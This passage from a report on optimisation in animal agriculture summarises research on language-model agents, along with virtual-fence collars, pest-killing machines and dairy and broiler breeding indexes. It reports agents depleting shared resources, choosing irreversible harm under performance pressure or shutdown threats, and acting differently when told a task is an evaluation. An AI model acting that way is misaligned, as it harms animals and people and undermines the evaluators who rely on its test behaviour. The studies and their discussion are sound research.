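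Piatti and colleagues ran 15 models for up to 12 simulated months on the lake and on two mathematically equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. When a newcomer told to pursue only its own profit joined an established group, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33.3%. Conversation reduced overuse by 21%.

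*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake experiment with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months every time, while the other nine models used up the fish within about two months. Adding one sentence to the prompt helped several of those nine, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which then lasted the full year. The sentence was a warning that if everyone took more than a stated amount, there would be fewer fish the next month.

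Piatti and colleagues designed that sentence to raise the moral question of what would happen if everybody did the same, but it also gives the agents the sustainable catch, already calculated. The improvement may therefore come as much from having that number as from moral reasoning. A harvest control rule supplies the same kind of number.

Curvo and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, in which agents sharing a house had to remove accumulating trash. The mathematics was the same as for the lake, but eight of eleven models lasted the year in every run, compared with three of them at the lake. The agents also discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, which they had not done with fish. As in HarvestBench, the wording of the task greatly changed the outcome.

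As with the simulated quotas, GovSim's scores do not depend on how the fish die. The agents can also fish less at any time without running short of anything they need.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) added that pressure. The shared resource is a reserve of electricity that regrows by the same formula as Clark's fish stock, fastest when half full. Four copies of a model each manage a household with surplus power by day and a shortage at night. Together the households need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from a reserve that holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. The agents can't talk to one another. The researchers told each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted, and warned it that heavy use could reduce the reserve's later capacity.

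The main experiment varied only how fast the reserve regrew. The study tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in 180 runs of 24 rounds each, including some extra checks. When the reserve could regrow by 11 kWh or more per round, all three models kept it, on average, at or above the level at which it regrows fastest. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh, its average level fell below that point by rounds 5 to 7. Over the whole run, the shortfall averaged between 39% and 58%, depending on the model.

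The households could have avoided this, and served their own interests, by switching off some appliances or sharing more of their daytime surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four purely selfish optimizers would preserve the reserve with a discount factor γ of 0.95 per round. With a γ of 0.90, the optimizers would run it down about as far as the language models did. The comparison is approximate because the optimizers could choose only policies that take and give fixed fractions every round. Still, the models behaved like Clark's impatient owner, although nobody had given them a discount rate.

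The three models are small or mid-sized, and a larger one might plan further ahead. Still, the results suggest that an agent that manages a healthy fishery well in a trial may behave quite differently once the stock is low and the crews still need their income.

### When nobody points out the harm

HarvestBench tells the model that a pig is directly ahead, but many harms on farms come from ordinary orders, such as a request for the cheapest feed or the fastest-growing chicks. The closest test of such orders is in tourism. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models booking tools and a customer's request that never mentions animal welfare. One customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The seven options are a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and five harmless outings such as a flamenco show.

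There are 13 such scenarios. The researchers varied prices, ratings and the order of the options, and scored 156 bookings per model. An agent that picked at random would avoid harming animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so only 19% of the time, and the other models fell in between.

The comparison with chance may make the models look worse than they are. Brazilek and colleagues deliberately wrote the harmful option as the best match for each request, and a competent travel agent doesn't choose at random. Someone who asks for Seville's traditional spectacle may well want the bullfight. The researchers haven't yet measured what human agents would book, and they themselves classified the activities as harmful or safe. The low scores show that the models seldom let animal welfare override the request.

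A second version of the prompt describes the employer as a travel company that favours experiences good for people, animals and places, but it does not rule out any particular booking. With this prompt, harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and by 48 on average. Because the prompt mentions animals, it is closer to the named criterion in HarvestBench than to the vague appeal to morality.

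Results also differed widely between activities. The models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time and a marine park in Orlando 1%. Scores tended to be higher for activities where animal welfare makes up more of the public discussion (rank correlation 0.58), though thirteen activities are too few to establish this firmly. If the pattern also holds for farming, models will be least likely to avoid routine practices that people rarely write about.

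Good behaviour in one of these tests poorly predicts good behaviour in the other. Among four models with scores on both, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at avoiding harmful bookings and the worst at avoiding animals while operating a tractor.

### Pressure and further training

A farm agent will also face targets. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) tested how models respond when instructions put more pressure on them to get results. Their earlier benchmark, *Bioalignment* (2026), measured only whether models prefer biological or synthetic solutions to engineering problems. Each scenario in the newer study offers one option that benefits people and nature and another that does irreversible harm for a quick gain. The pressure rises through six levels, the first five being neutral wording, a performance target, a single permitted measure of success, a threat to shut the model down,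 and an order to ignore side effects.

Northen and Wang first ran Qwen3-30B, a model anyone can download, on 22 irreversible scenarios at each level of pressure. It never chose the harmful option at the two lowest levels, so it would have had a perfect score on a test without pressure. At the next four levels, it chose the harmful option in 2, 3, 14 and 17 scenarios as the pressure rose.

The researchers then trained three versions of the model on a small collection of documents about decisions that benefit people, nature and AI systems together, partly adapted from World Bank project evaluations. Under the strongest pressure, these versions chose harm in 1, 4 and 7 of the 22 scenarios. All three still went ahead in 16 control cases where acting was right, such as treating crop pests, so they had not simply learned to refuse. They were also less affected by a prompt that told the model to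 speak warmly about sustainability but let the near-term business figure decide. With that prompt and no other pressure, the original model chose harm in 20 scenarios and the best trained version in 2.

The version with the most intensive training did worst of the three, which surprised Northen and Wang. But each result comes from a single run, and when they reran the original model with a newer software library, its average rate of harmful choices fell from 25% to about 20%. That shift is two-thirds of the spread among the trained versions, so their order is uncertain, but the gap between the trained versions and the untrained model is much larger than the shift.

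Northen and Wang also scored 21 commercial and open models, whose average rates of harmful choices ranged from 0% to 93%. Two Claude models scored 0%, but Claude models had helped write the scenarios, and Northen and Wang acknowledge that this may have favoured them. They keep the scenarios secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the choices labelled harmful really are worse.

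Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried a similar remedy in April and found that it can wear off. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on about 2,500 synthetic reports that link helpful AI assistants with compassion for animals. For comparison, they trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then answered 26 questions about animals, and another language model graded the written replies.

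| Further training on unrelated material | After reports | After questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 samples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 samples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The reports gave a large advantage, but later training removed it. Companies usually train a model on far more than 5,000 samples before they release it, although they could also use many more reports. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copy trained on questions and answers learned from about 27 times less text on compassion. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also haven't checked the marking against human experts. The test scores what a model writes about animals, which may differ from what it does when it controls a tractor.

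### From text games to working farms

These tests are all sets of short text exchanges, and the models may recognize them as tests. In HarvestBench, several models called the task a game or a simulation in their reasoning. DeepSeek V3.1 once justified killing on those grounds, yet it killed only 2.4% of animals overall. Recognizing a test could also make a model behave better than it would in real use, and Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate did fall by almost half when the briefing called the shift an evaluation. In the travel test, another small language model searched 3,120 transcripts for explicit remarks that the exchange was a test and found none. This search would miss any suspicion that a model did not write down.

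The games may be easier than farms in one respect. HarvestBench lists every animal on the map and identifies the one in front of the tractor. A model running a barn would receive a column of ammonia readings and have to infer from them that the birds were suffering.

The researchers who ran the animal tests also want to influence how AI is developed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who both contributed to HarvestBench and the travel test, belong to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which works to make AI systems more compassionate. Northen and Wang's Bioaligned Labs trains models to value living systems. These aims are unlikely to bias a count of dead animals, which a program can make, but they could affect design choices such as making the bullfight the best match for a request. It would be useful for an independent group to repeat these tests, as Curvo and colleagues did with GovSim.

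None of these studies put a language model in charge of a real farm, crop or tank. The two projects that come closest to farm management used simulated greenhouses (*SlowLab*) and replayed field records (*Mímir*). Someone may have connected a language model to a pump or a heater without publishing the results, but the kill rates in HarvestBench can't yet be compared with published rates from a working farm.

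## Field trials: virtual fences and automated pest control

The language models in those tests drove simulated tractors, but much simpler software already controls live cattle. A virtual fence is a boundary that exists only on a map. Each animal wears a collar that plays a warning sound near the boundary, then gives an electric pulse if the animal keeps going. Researchers have followed collared cattle and sheep on pastures in trials lasting 12 days to a year, so their results reflect loose collars, startled herds and human mistakes, which simulators usually leave out.

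### How a collar decides

The farmer draws the boundary in a phone app, and the collar enforces it without asking anyone. Several studies describe the rule that Nofence, a Norwegian maker, uses:

1. The collar finds its position by satellite. It updates that position every 15 minutes when the animal is far from the boundary, according to *Behavior Classification of Cattle in a Virtual Fencing System*. Within 30 metres it does so once a second, and within 3.5 metres four times a second, according to *Stress indicators in dairy cows adapting to virtual fencing*.
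2. When the animal gets close, the collar plays tones of rising pitch for 5 to 20 seconds. They stop if it turns away.
3. If the animal keeps going, the collar gives a pulse of 0.2 joules at 3,000 volts for one second. It judges the risk of a crossing from the animal's position, heading and speed, as *Cortisol in Manure from Cattle Enclosed with Nofence Virtual Fencing* explains.
4. If the animal doesn't slow down, turn or stop, it gets another pulse, up to a maximum of three.
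5. After the third pulse, the collar counts the animal as escaped and alerts the owner. It keeps reporting the animal's position but gives no more tones or pulses until the animal walks back in.

The learner is the cow, not the collar, and it learns by trial and error from a signal that someone else designed, much as a program does in reinforcement learning.

The three-pulse maximum is a welfare constraint, expressed as a forbidden action, that applies to each animal separately. It protects an animal that has bolted or doesn't understand the signal, since more pulses would hurt it without bringing it back. After the third pulse, the fence stops working for that animal, so the limit directly reduces the farmer's control.

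It limits the pulses per escape, however, not per day. A heifer that walks back in and tries again can receive three more, and one that turns around after the first pulse each time never reaches the maximum, however often she tries. In *Welfare indicators for young dairy heifers managed with virtual fencing*, Liffen, Vaccargiu and colleagues (2026) worked in northern Sweden under a stricter ethics permit, which required them to remove any heifer that received five or more pulses in a day. They had to remove 2 of their 15 virtually fenced heifers. Both had heard more than 200 warnings a day for 10 to 15 days in a row, and one heard 619 in a single day, an average of one every 2.3 minutes. On a commercial farm without such a permit, a heifer like this depends on the farmer to read the collar's records and decide to act.

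| Collar | When the tone starts | Pulse | Maximum before shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nofence | Near the boundary | 0.2 J at 3,000 V for 1 second | 3 pulses |
| eShepherd | Near the boundary | 800 V for under 1 second; energy not published | 3 pairs of tone and pulse |
| Monil (used in Sweden) | After the animal crosses | 0.25 J at 2,000 V for 0.1 second | 3 tones and 3 pulses |

Other limits are secret. An early eShepherd prototype gave no pulses to a running animal and went into standby after a certain number of pulses within a certain time. *Temporary Exclusion of Cattle from a Riparian Zone Using Virtual Fencing Technology* describes both rules but omits the thresholds because the maker considered them "commercial in confidence". Without them, a veterinarian can't judge whether the limits are strict enough.

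An ordinary electric fence may deliver up to 5 joules, 25 times as much energy as a Nofence collar, but its pulse is shorter than the collar's, at less than a hundredth of a second. It isn't clear from these figures which hurts more. In 2025 researchers in Tasmania tested how dairy cows respond to pulses of different energies, according to the Tasmanian Institute of Agriculture's *Virtual fencing research* (2026). Halter, which makes such collars, helps fund the institute's work on virtual fencing.

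### Learning an invisible boundary

An animal can see an electric fence, but it has to discover a virtual one. Pinto, Bodt and colleagues (2026), in *Animal Individual Factors Dictate Learning Strategy*, followed 171 beef cattle through 12 days of training on an organic farm in Brandenburg, Germany. They first put the virtual boundary 5 metres from a real electric fence. Later they moved it 50 metres away and then to other sides of the paddock, so that the cattle had to rely on the tone instead of a familiar place. The main measure was

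success ratio = (tones − pulses) / tones

The herd's daily average rose from 0.50 on the first day to 0.83 on the last, meaning that roughly half the warnings ended in a pulse at the start and roughly one in six at the end. Eighteen animals crossed the boundary on each of the second and third days, one crossed on the fourth, and none crossed after that.

Individual animals differed widely from the average. Over the 12 days, the collars gave 1,544 pulses, about nine per animal, but four animals never triggered their collars. Another heard 101 tones and received 11 pulses. Differences between individuals accounted for 39% of the variation in the daily ratio, and only 102 of the 171 animals reached a ratio of 0.8 on any day. The ratio fell from about 0.8 to 0.7 among cattle under 13 months old, but rose from 0.45 to 0.9 among those over two years old. A farmer who ends training when the herd's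 average looks good may end it too early for some animals.

The published statistics overstate the certainty of the comparisons between ages and breeds. One test uses 1.7 million degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of data), although 171 animals over 12 days can supply at most 2,052 daily ratios. Angus cattle received about half as many pulses a day as Salers cattle, but Pinto and colleagues suspect that this is due more to differences between individual animals than to breed.

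More pulses at the start did not make an animal learn faster. Pinto and colleagues found almost no relationship between the pulses an animal received in the first two days and its later improvement (r² = 0.001). In *Differential response of Angus-Hereford and Rarámuri Criollo cattle*, cows that received more signals early on took longer to respect the boundary. Motivation also mattered in Brandenburg, where more cattle approached the virtual boundary after someone accidentally placed feed near it on day 6, and the success ratio fell to 0.56. Cattle that receive few pulses on good pasture may receive many more when the grass inside the boundary runs out.

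Nofence reports much better figures. The company says animals turn back at the tone in 96% of cases, receive a pulse in 4% and escape in 0.3% (Walthard 2026, *Der unsichtbare Zaun*, in a Swiss farming newspaper). An independent Dutch trial suggests that the 4% is realistic for trained cattle but not for those still learning. *Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake* (de Bruijn, Burgers and colleagues 2025) compared 32 dairy cows wearing Nofence collars with 32 behind electric fences. Half of each group moved to new grass every day and half every week. The table shows tones and pulses per cow per day.

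| Period | Tones, moved weekly | Pulses, moved weekly | Tones, moved daily | Pulses, moved daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (4 days) | 8.2 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Week 1 | 10.0 | 0.84 | 11.6 | 0.80 |
| Week 2 | 9.8 | 0.56 | 16.3 | 1.1 |
| Week 3 | 9.4 | 0.25 | 16.5 | 0.23 |
| Week 4 | 6.4 | 0.18 | 14.1 | 0.18 |

During training, about a fifth of the tones led to a pulse. By the fourth week, the share was below 3% in both groups. The cows that moved daily heard twice as many tones as the other group by then, perhaps because each had a third as much space, but they received no more pulses.

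These counts exclude six days on which staff switched the collars off too late or the system switched off some collars several minutes before others. Cows whose collars were still active followed their herd mates toward the barn and received many pulses for walking where people wanted them to go. The researchers excluded these days because they wanted to measure learning, but an estimate of how many pulses a cow receives on a working farm should include them.

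### Compliance and welfare

Farmers and manufacturers usually ask first whether a virtual fence keeps animals in. *Virtual fencing delivers 99pc sheep, 96pc cattle compliance in US grazing trial* (Nason, 2026) reports on a year-long trial at Oklahoma State University in which sheep and cattle wore Nofence collars. Depending on the part of the trial, the two species shared a virtual paddock, each had its own, or only one had a virtual boundary. Compliance was 99% for sheep and 96% for cattle, although the researchers had expected sheep to do worse. The figures come from a talk that Megan Weil, a master's student, gave at a field day in Australia.

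The researchers calculated compliance from about 96 satellite positions per collar per day. If compliance is the share of positions inside the boundary, 96% could mean that each animal spent almost an hour a day outside, or that most cattle never left and a few were out for days. These cases are very different for both the farmer and the animals.

High compliance is also compatible with poor welfare. A stronger pulse or a tighter collar would probably keep more cattle in by making a crossing more painful. Weil suggests that some animals didn't feel the pulse because their collars were loose. If a maker adjusted its collars to maximize compliance, the compliance rate wouldn't show when the pulse had become too painful. Low compliance can have several causes, including a broken collar or, in Weil's words, "a stubborn heifer" who wants the food more than she fears the pulse.

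The success ratio measures learning better than compliance does, but it doesn't measure welfare either. A cow that hears two tones and receives no electric pulses scores a perfect 1. She may have understood the tone, or she may be too frightened to graze near the boundary. To tell these apart, researchers use a *confidence ratio*, which multiplies the success ratio by the number of tones without a pulse (capped at 20) and divides by 20. This cow scores only 0.1. A second cow that hears 40 tones and receives 10 pulses scores 0.75, even though she has been shocked and the first cow hasn't.

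The number of pulses each animal receives is a closer measure of welfare, and the collar already records it. But it doesn't measure fear of the tone, lost grazing near the boundary or lasting stress. Researchers look for lasting stress by measuring cortisol, a stress hormone. Cortisol in milk reflects the previous hours, and cortisol in hair the previous weeks or months.

In the Dutch trial, neither the hair measure nor the milk measure differed between the virtual and electric fences, nor did milk yield or the time cows spent active. The hair result is more useful because the researchers took the milk samples at morning milking. They acknowledge that these samples reflect stress during the night, when the cows were indoors and away from both kinds of fence.

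The Swedish trial found higher hair cortisol in virtually fenced heifers after 110 days, averaging 18.6 picograms per milligram compared with 11.6 in heifers behind an electric fence. The virtually fenced heifers had also gained less weight, 85 kilograms compared with 111. The two heifers that received the most electric pulses had already left the trial, so they can't explain these differences.

Neither result proves that the collars harmed the heifers. The electric fence lost power during one two-week period and the heifers behind it got into fresh grass next door, which could account for some of their extra weight. Hair colour affects cortisol readings, and Liffen and colleagues didn't adjust for it. Exercise also raises cortisol. Each group had its own paddock, so something specific to one paddock, such as passing dogs, could have caused the difference. Liffen and colleagues conclude that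 there was a physiological response without clear evidence of poor welfare. They call the rise in cortisol slight, which understates a 60% increase.

Behaviour is a third kind of evidence, because cattle need many hours of rest and a drop in lying time can show that something is disturbing them. Liffen and colleagues found no significant difference in lying or grazing, but they had only five days of observations. They cite an earlier trial in which steers behind virtual fences lay down less. In *Effectiveness of virtual fencing in a mountain environment*, heifers kept a regular daily rhythm of activity behind both kinds of fence, but the rhythm weakened in weeks when a virtual boundary moved.

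The evidence is fairly good that virtual fences cause trained adult cows no more lasting stress than electric fences do. It is weaker for calves and young heifers. It is weakest for the few animals in each herd that keep testing the boundary, because herd averages hide their responses and researchers may have to remove them under the ethics permit before the final measurements.

### The dispute over legalization

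In October 2026, 21 authors from 12 German research and farming institutions published an assessment of this evidence. They found no long-term harm to welfare or health compared with conventional electric fences, according to idw's press release *Virtuelle Zäune für Weidetiere* (2026). Both kinds of fence can cause short-term distress when an animal receives a pulse. German law does not currently allow ordinary commercial use of collars that give electric pulses. The authors recommend allowing them as a supplement to physical fences, with further research on working farms. Farmers could do without a fixed outer fence only in justified exceptions, such as on dikes or in the Alps.

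The Swedish trial supports keeping the outer fence. On three occasions, all the heifers left the virtual paddock together and stayed out for hours before they returned on their own. Liffen and colleagues suspect that wild animals or dogs frightened them. A highway ran beside the field, and a physical fence stood between it and the heifers. An outer fence also lets a designer set a strict limit on pulses, because an animal still can't reach the road after its collar stops pulsing. Insurance may also require the outer fence, according to Ökolandbau NRW (2026), an organic farming service in western Germany.

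Switzerland bans virtual fences, and Swiss Animal Protection, a campaign group, has reservations about lifting the ban. Its spokesman Manuel Iseli told Walthard that animals repeatedly show discomfort at the tones and pulses. He added that some unpredictability remains even after they learn, whereas they can easily see and avoid fencing tape. *A Framework to Assess the Impact of New Animal Management Technologies* raised a similar concern in 2018, that animals might receive more shocks from a fence they can't see. Iseli also doubts the advertised benefit of free movement for wildlife, since single-strand cattle fences seldom block wild animals.

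Agroscope, the Swiss government's agricultural research centre, studied the collars from 2021 to 2023. Cortisol stayed low and matched that of cattle behind physical fences, and the only notable change in behaviour was slightly more aggression in the first days. But Massimiliano Probo, a co-author, says other studies have found negative effects, depending on the species, the type of animal and how people use the fence.

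Part of the disagreement is about what virtual fences should be compared with. The German paper compares them with electric fences, and most of the evidence indicates that they are no worse. An animal now kept behind wood or stone, however, would go from receiving no shocks to receiving some. The collars may also have benefits that a physical fence can't provide. A couple who farm a steep Norwegian fjord told Nofence that the position data helped them find a goat trapped in a crevice, and they use the app to keep animals away from waterfalls.

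### Machines that kill pests

Some farmers and researchers use virtual fences to keep cattle off riverbanks. This benefits the river, but the cattle receive electric pulses. The trade-off is similar but much more severe in automated pest control, which kills some animals to protect others.

*Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) describes COTSbot, a robotic submarine for Australia's Great Barrier Reef. It navigates by itself, uses image recognition to look for crown-of-thorns starfish, and carries 200 lethal injections. The starfish eat coral, and the authority that manages the reef considers them, along with climate change, a significant cause of the reef's recent decline. They are native to the reef but threaten it when their numbers increase sharply.

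On land, Australian conservation managers use a stationary device called the Felixer to kill feral cats, which hunt small native mammals and birds. Its sensors measure the outline and movement of a passing animal. If the pattern matches a cat, the device sprays poisonous gel onto the animal's fur, and the cat swallows the poison when it grooms itself.

Both machines need to recognize their target, and the usual measure of success is how rarely they attack anything else. That depends on the site as well as the machine. In an invented example, a submarine recognizes 99% of the starfish it passes and mistakes one in a thousand other objects for a starfish. If it passes 100 other objects for every starfish, about 9% of its injections, or 18 of its 200 doses, go into something else. If the programme succeeds and starfish become ten times rarer, the share rises to about half, even though the recognition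 software is just as accurate. A trial during an outbreak can therefore make the machine look safer than it will be later.

Even if a device lets 1,000 native animals pass in a trial without firing, its true error rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At a site where 50,000 native animals pass in a year, that would mean up to 150 poisonings. The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across species. A quoll, a spotted marsupial about the size of a small cat, is more likely to set off a cat detector than a lizard is. A useful limit on errors would therefore apply to each species separately.

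A person could approve each kill as a safeguard, but this is difficult in both settings. Radio barely travels through seawater, so a submarine would need a cable or have to surface to send a picture, and a cat walks past a fixed device in seconds. People can more easily approve a site, by running the device without poison for a few weeks and checking photographs of the animals it would have sprayed. After that, the device operates without anyone approving each kill. Chapman and colleagues ask who is then responsible for a bad outcome, and note that legal negligence requires the harm to have been foreseeable. Published error rates for each species would make it harder to claim that a quoll's death was unforeseeable.

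All of these safeguards protect animals other than the target. The usual aim is to protect as much native wildlife as possible, subject to a chance constraint, which limits the probability of killing non-target animals. Even a very strict limit does not make the target's death less painful. A person who checks photographs decides only whether the animal is a cat. Whether it matters that the safeguards ignore the target's suffering depends on the species. A starfish has no brain, and there is little evidence that it feels anything, but a cat certainly can suffer, and the poison in a Felixer, sodium fluoroacetate, can take hours to kill it.

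Counting the cat's suffering would affect the choice of poison and could affect the whole plan, though it would not necessarily end the killing. Suppose one programme kills 100 cats in its first year, puts up a fence and then kills 5 a year, while another kills 40 a year indefinitely. If both protect native wildlife equally well and meet the limit, only cost separates them under the usual aim, even though over ten years the first kills 145 cats and the second kills 400.

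Defenders of cat control can reply that killing a feral cat may reduce total suffering even if its death is painful, because a cat kills many animals over its life, often slowly. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how the prey would otherwise die, since many would starve or be killed by other predators. It is also a reason to count the suffering of every animal involved, and it doesn't justify choosing a slow poison over a fast one.

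## Breeding records: selection on a written index

A selection index is a written objective, a score that breeders try to raise in every generation. American dairy farmers have chosen bulls by a computed score since 1971, so its side effects have had more than fifty years to build up, whereas the longest virtual-fence trial lasted one year. The best-documented index is Net Merit, which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses to rank dairy cattle by the lifetime profit it expects from their daughters.

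People run this system, not an autonomous agent. Government scientists work out the weights, and the board of the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB) approved the current ones in December 2024 (CDCB, *National dairy genetic index update base change set for April 2025*). Farmers decide whose semen to buy using estimates that CDCB publishes three times a year (Choices, *After a decade of genomic testing are milk yields being impacted*). They can ignore the ranking, and many were slow to use new traits in the 1990s. But when thousands of farmers follow similar scores for decades, the herd changes much as it would under a single optimizer.

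USDA (2025) scores each animal on the advantages it is expected to pass on to its daughters, and weights each trait by the profit from one more unit of it. A pound of butterfat is worth $5.01, and a percentage point of pregnancy rate is worth $6. USDA's example bull scores $1,171. His daughters' extra fat contributes $571 of that, and their slightly low pregnancy rate subtracts 60 cents.

### How a trait changes without a weight

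Many genes affect more than one trait, so selecting on one trait, X, also changes another, Y, that breeders ignore. The standard formula for this *correlated response* is

change in Y per generation = i × h_X × h_Y × r × σ_Y

The selection intensity i is how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above the average in X. Each h is the square root of a heritability, which is the share of the differences between animals that comes from genes they can pass on. The genetic correlation r, between −1 and 1, describes how far the genes that raise X also raise Y. σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y among the animals.

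Suppose X is milk yield and Y is a fertility score with a standard deviation of 10 units. Breeders keep about the best 38% of animals, which gives an intensity of 1. The square roots of the heritabilities are 0.5 and 0.3 (so the heritabilities themselves are 0.25 and 0.09), and the genetic correlation is −0.4:

1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × (−0.4) × 10 = −0.6

Fertility falls by 0.6 units a generation. A farmer whose cows commonly differ by 10 units would hardly notice, but after ten generations the loss is 6 units if the genetic parameters stay the same. If the correlation were positive, fertility would have improved as a side effect. Breeding outcomes can therefore be better than the omission theorem implies, because the theorem assumes that every omitted interest competes with the objective.

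Giving fertility a weight doesn't necessarily stop its decline. If breeders knew each animal's genetic merit exactly, fertility in this example would keep falling unless its weight were at least 40% as large as the weight on milk, with both traits measured in genetic standard deviations. At 40%, fertility would hold steady and milk yield would improve about 8% more slowly.

### Milk yield and fertility

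Between 1964 and 2004, the yearly milk yield of American Holsteins rose 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms per cow, and the cows came to need about 30 more days to conceive. The University of Minnesota has kept one group of Holsteins without selection since 1964, alongside another that it selected for milk and managed in the same way. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that both national trends appeared in the selected cows but not in the unselected ones, which suggests that selection explains the trends better than feeding or herd size does.

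This is strong evidence that selection caused the decline, although different management might have suited the high-yielding cows better. Genetic data also support this conclusion. In the parts of the genome that selection had changed, Ma and colleagues found 198 genes with known roles in fertility. The trade-off between milk yield and pregnancy rate was stronger around those genes than across the whole genome.

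USDA did not publish a genetic evaluation of cow fertility until 2003, almost forty years after the start of that record. One reason is that the trait is hard to select for. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a heritability of 0.04 for *daughter pregnancy rate*, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. With heritability this low, a bull's influence shows only in the records of many daughters. But breeders elsewhere had selected for such traits much earlier. *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (VanRaden, 2004) notes that Sweden's index already had 12 traits in 1975, and that before 1994 only Scandinavian countries had health traits in their national indexes.

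Another likely reason is that the harm cost farmers little. VanRaden's cost estimates add up to about $1.47 for each extra day before a cow conceives, so 30 extra days cost a farmer about $44 per lactation. The extra 5,015 kilograms of milk were worth about $1,400 a year at 2003 prices, before the cost of feed, so a farmer would accept the delay to get the milk. The harm was greater for some cows, because poor fertility lowers milk production and is therefore one of the most frequent reasons for culling, according to *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index*.

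The 2003 revision added the missing trait, daughter pregnancy rate, and gave it 7% of the total weight. VanRaden and Seykora (2003) explain in *Changes to Evaluation System* that the weight for this trait and for easier calving came mainly from milk volume and length of productive life. Genetic merit for pregnancy rate had fallen by 1 percentage point in the 1990s, and VanRaden expected it to rise by 1 point over the next decade. Yield would improve slightly more slowly, but he estimated that the whole revision would still be worth an extra $5 million a year nationally.

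The table shows how the weights have changed, as percentages of the total. The percentages don't show whether breeders select for more or less of a trait.

| Year | Milk, fat, protein | Productive life | Daughter pregnancy rate | Other fertility traits | Disease and deaths | Size and feed intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1994 | 74 | 20 | – | – | 6 | – |
| 2003 | 55 | 11 | 7 | – | 9 | 3 |
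| 2010 | 35 | 22 | 11 | – | 10 | 6 |
| 2021 | 39 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| 2025 | 39 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 25 |

(The remainder is for calving and the shape of the udder, feet and legs. The disease column includes cell counts in milk, a sign of udder infection.)

Pregnancy rates have risen since 2000. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes the rise partly to the change in selection. It also credits better management, including programmes that schedule insemination, because actual pregnancy rates rose faster than genetic merit.

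The weight on daughter pregnancy rate then fell from 11% to 3%. Part of that weight moved to newer measures, such as the share of inseminations that succeed. The value of a percentage point also dropped, from $17 in 2003 to $6, partly because USDA now assigns some of the cost to those measures. In a separate index for grazing herds, whose cows need to calve in season, a point is worth $17.30.

With the 2025 weights, USDA expects genetic merit for daughter pregnancy rate to fall by 0.2 points per decade, a fifth of the decline in the 1990s. The correlation between that trait and the whole index was 0.00 under the 2000 formula, which gave fertility no weight, rose to 0.15 under the 2003 formula, and is now −0.02. A trait can therefore stay in the index and lose almost all the protection that inclusion once gave it. The outlook for fertility as a whole is better, since USDA expects conception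 rates to rise by more than 2 points per decade.

USDA states that Net Merit assigns no monetary value to animal welfare. Under CDCB's *Lifetime Merit Indexes*, a trait qualifies for inclusion if it has both economic value and genetic variation. The index counts a case of mastitis, a painful udder infection, as a $98 loss from treatment, labour and lost milk. If a new drug halved that cost, the weight on mastitis would fall, although the infection might hurt the cow just as much before treatment.

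Even so, selecting for profit protects cows in many ways. USDA expects resistance to all six recorded diseases to improve, and productive life to lengthen by almost eight months per decade. Lameness isn't one of the six, though the index does include a score for the shape of the feet and legs, with a weight of about 1%. USDA expects that score to get worse, which is unsurprising given its small weight.

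A quarter of the index's weight now favours smaller cows and cows that eat less than their size and milk yield would predict. A cow might eat less than predicted because she digests her feed well or because she has smaller body reserves, and her score would be the same in either case. Feed intake entered the index only in 2021, so any side effects have had little time to show.

### Broiler growth and walking

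Broiler chickens grew about 25 grams a day in the middle of the twentieth century and 100 grams a day fifty years later, according to *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008). The 100-gram figure is probably a peak, since a conventional bird that reaches 2.5 kilograms in 40 days averages about 62 grams a day. The British government commissioned the paper's survey to find out how well such birds walk. Veterinarians visited 176 flocks about three days before slaughter and scored the gait of some 51,000 birds from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand).

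At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of the birds scored 3 or worse and 3.3% scored 4 or 5, meaning they could barely walk or could not walk at all. The true figures were probably higher, because two large companies declined to take part and the sample had too few of the birds that farms keep longest after thinning. Birds that score 3 or worse may be in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites experiments in which lame birds chose feed containing a painkiller and walked better after receiving one.

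Two international companies supplied most of the world's broilers, and birds from one of them walked better. Replacing a flock of the worse breed with the better one was associated with an improvement of 0.24 points in the average score. By the survey's estimates, a farmer who kept the worse breed would need one of the following to match it:

- slaughter five days earlier
- three more hours of darkness a day
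- 18.5 kilograms fewer birds per square metre

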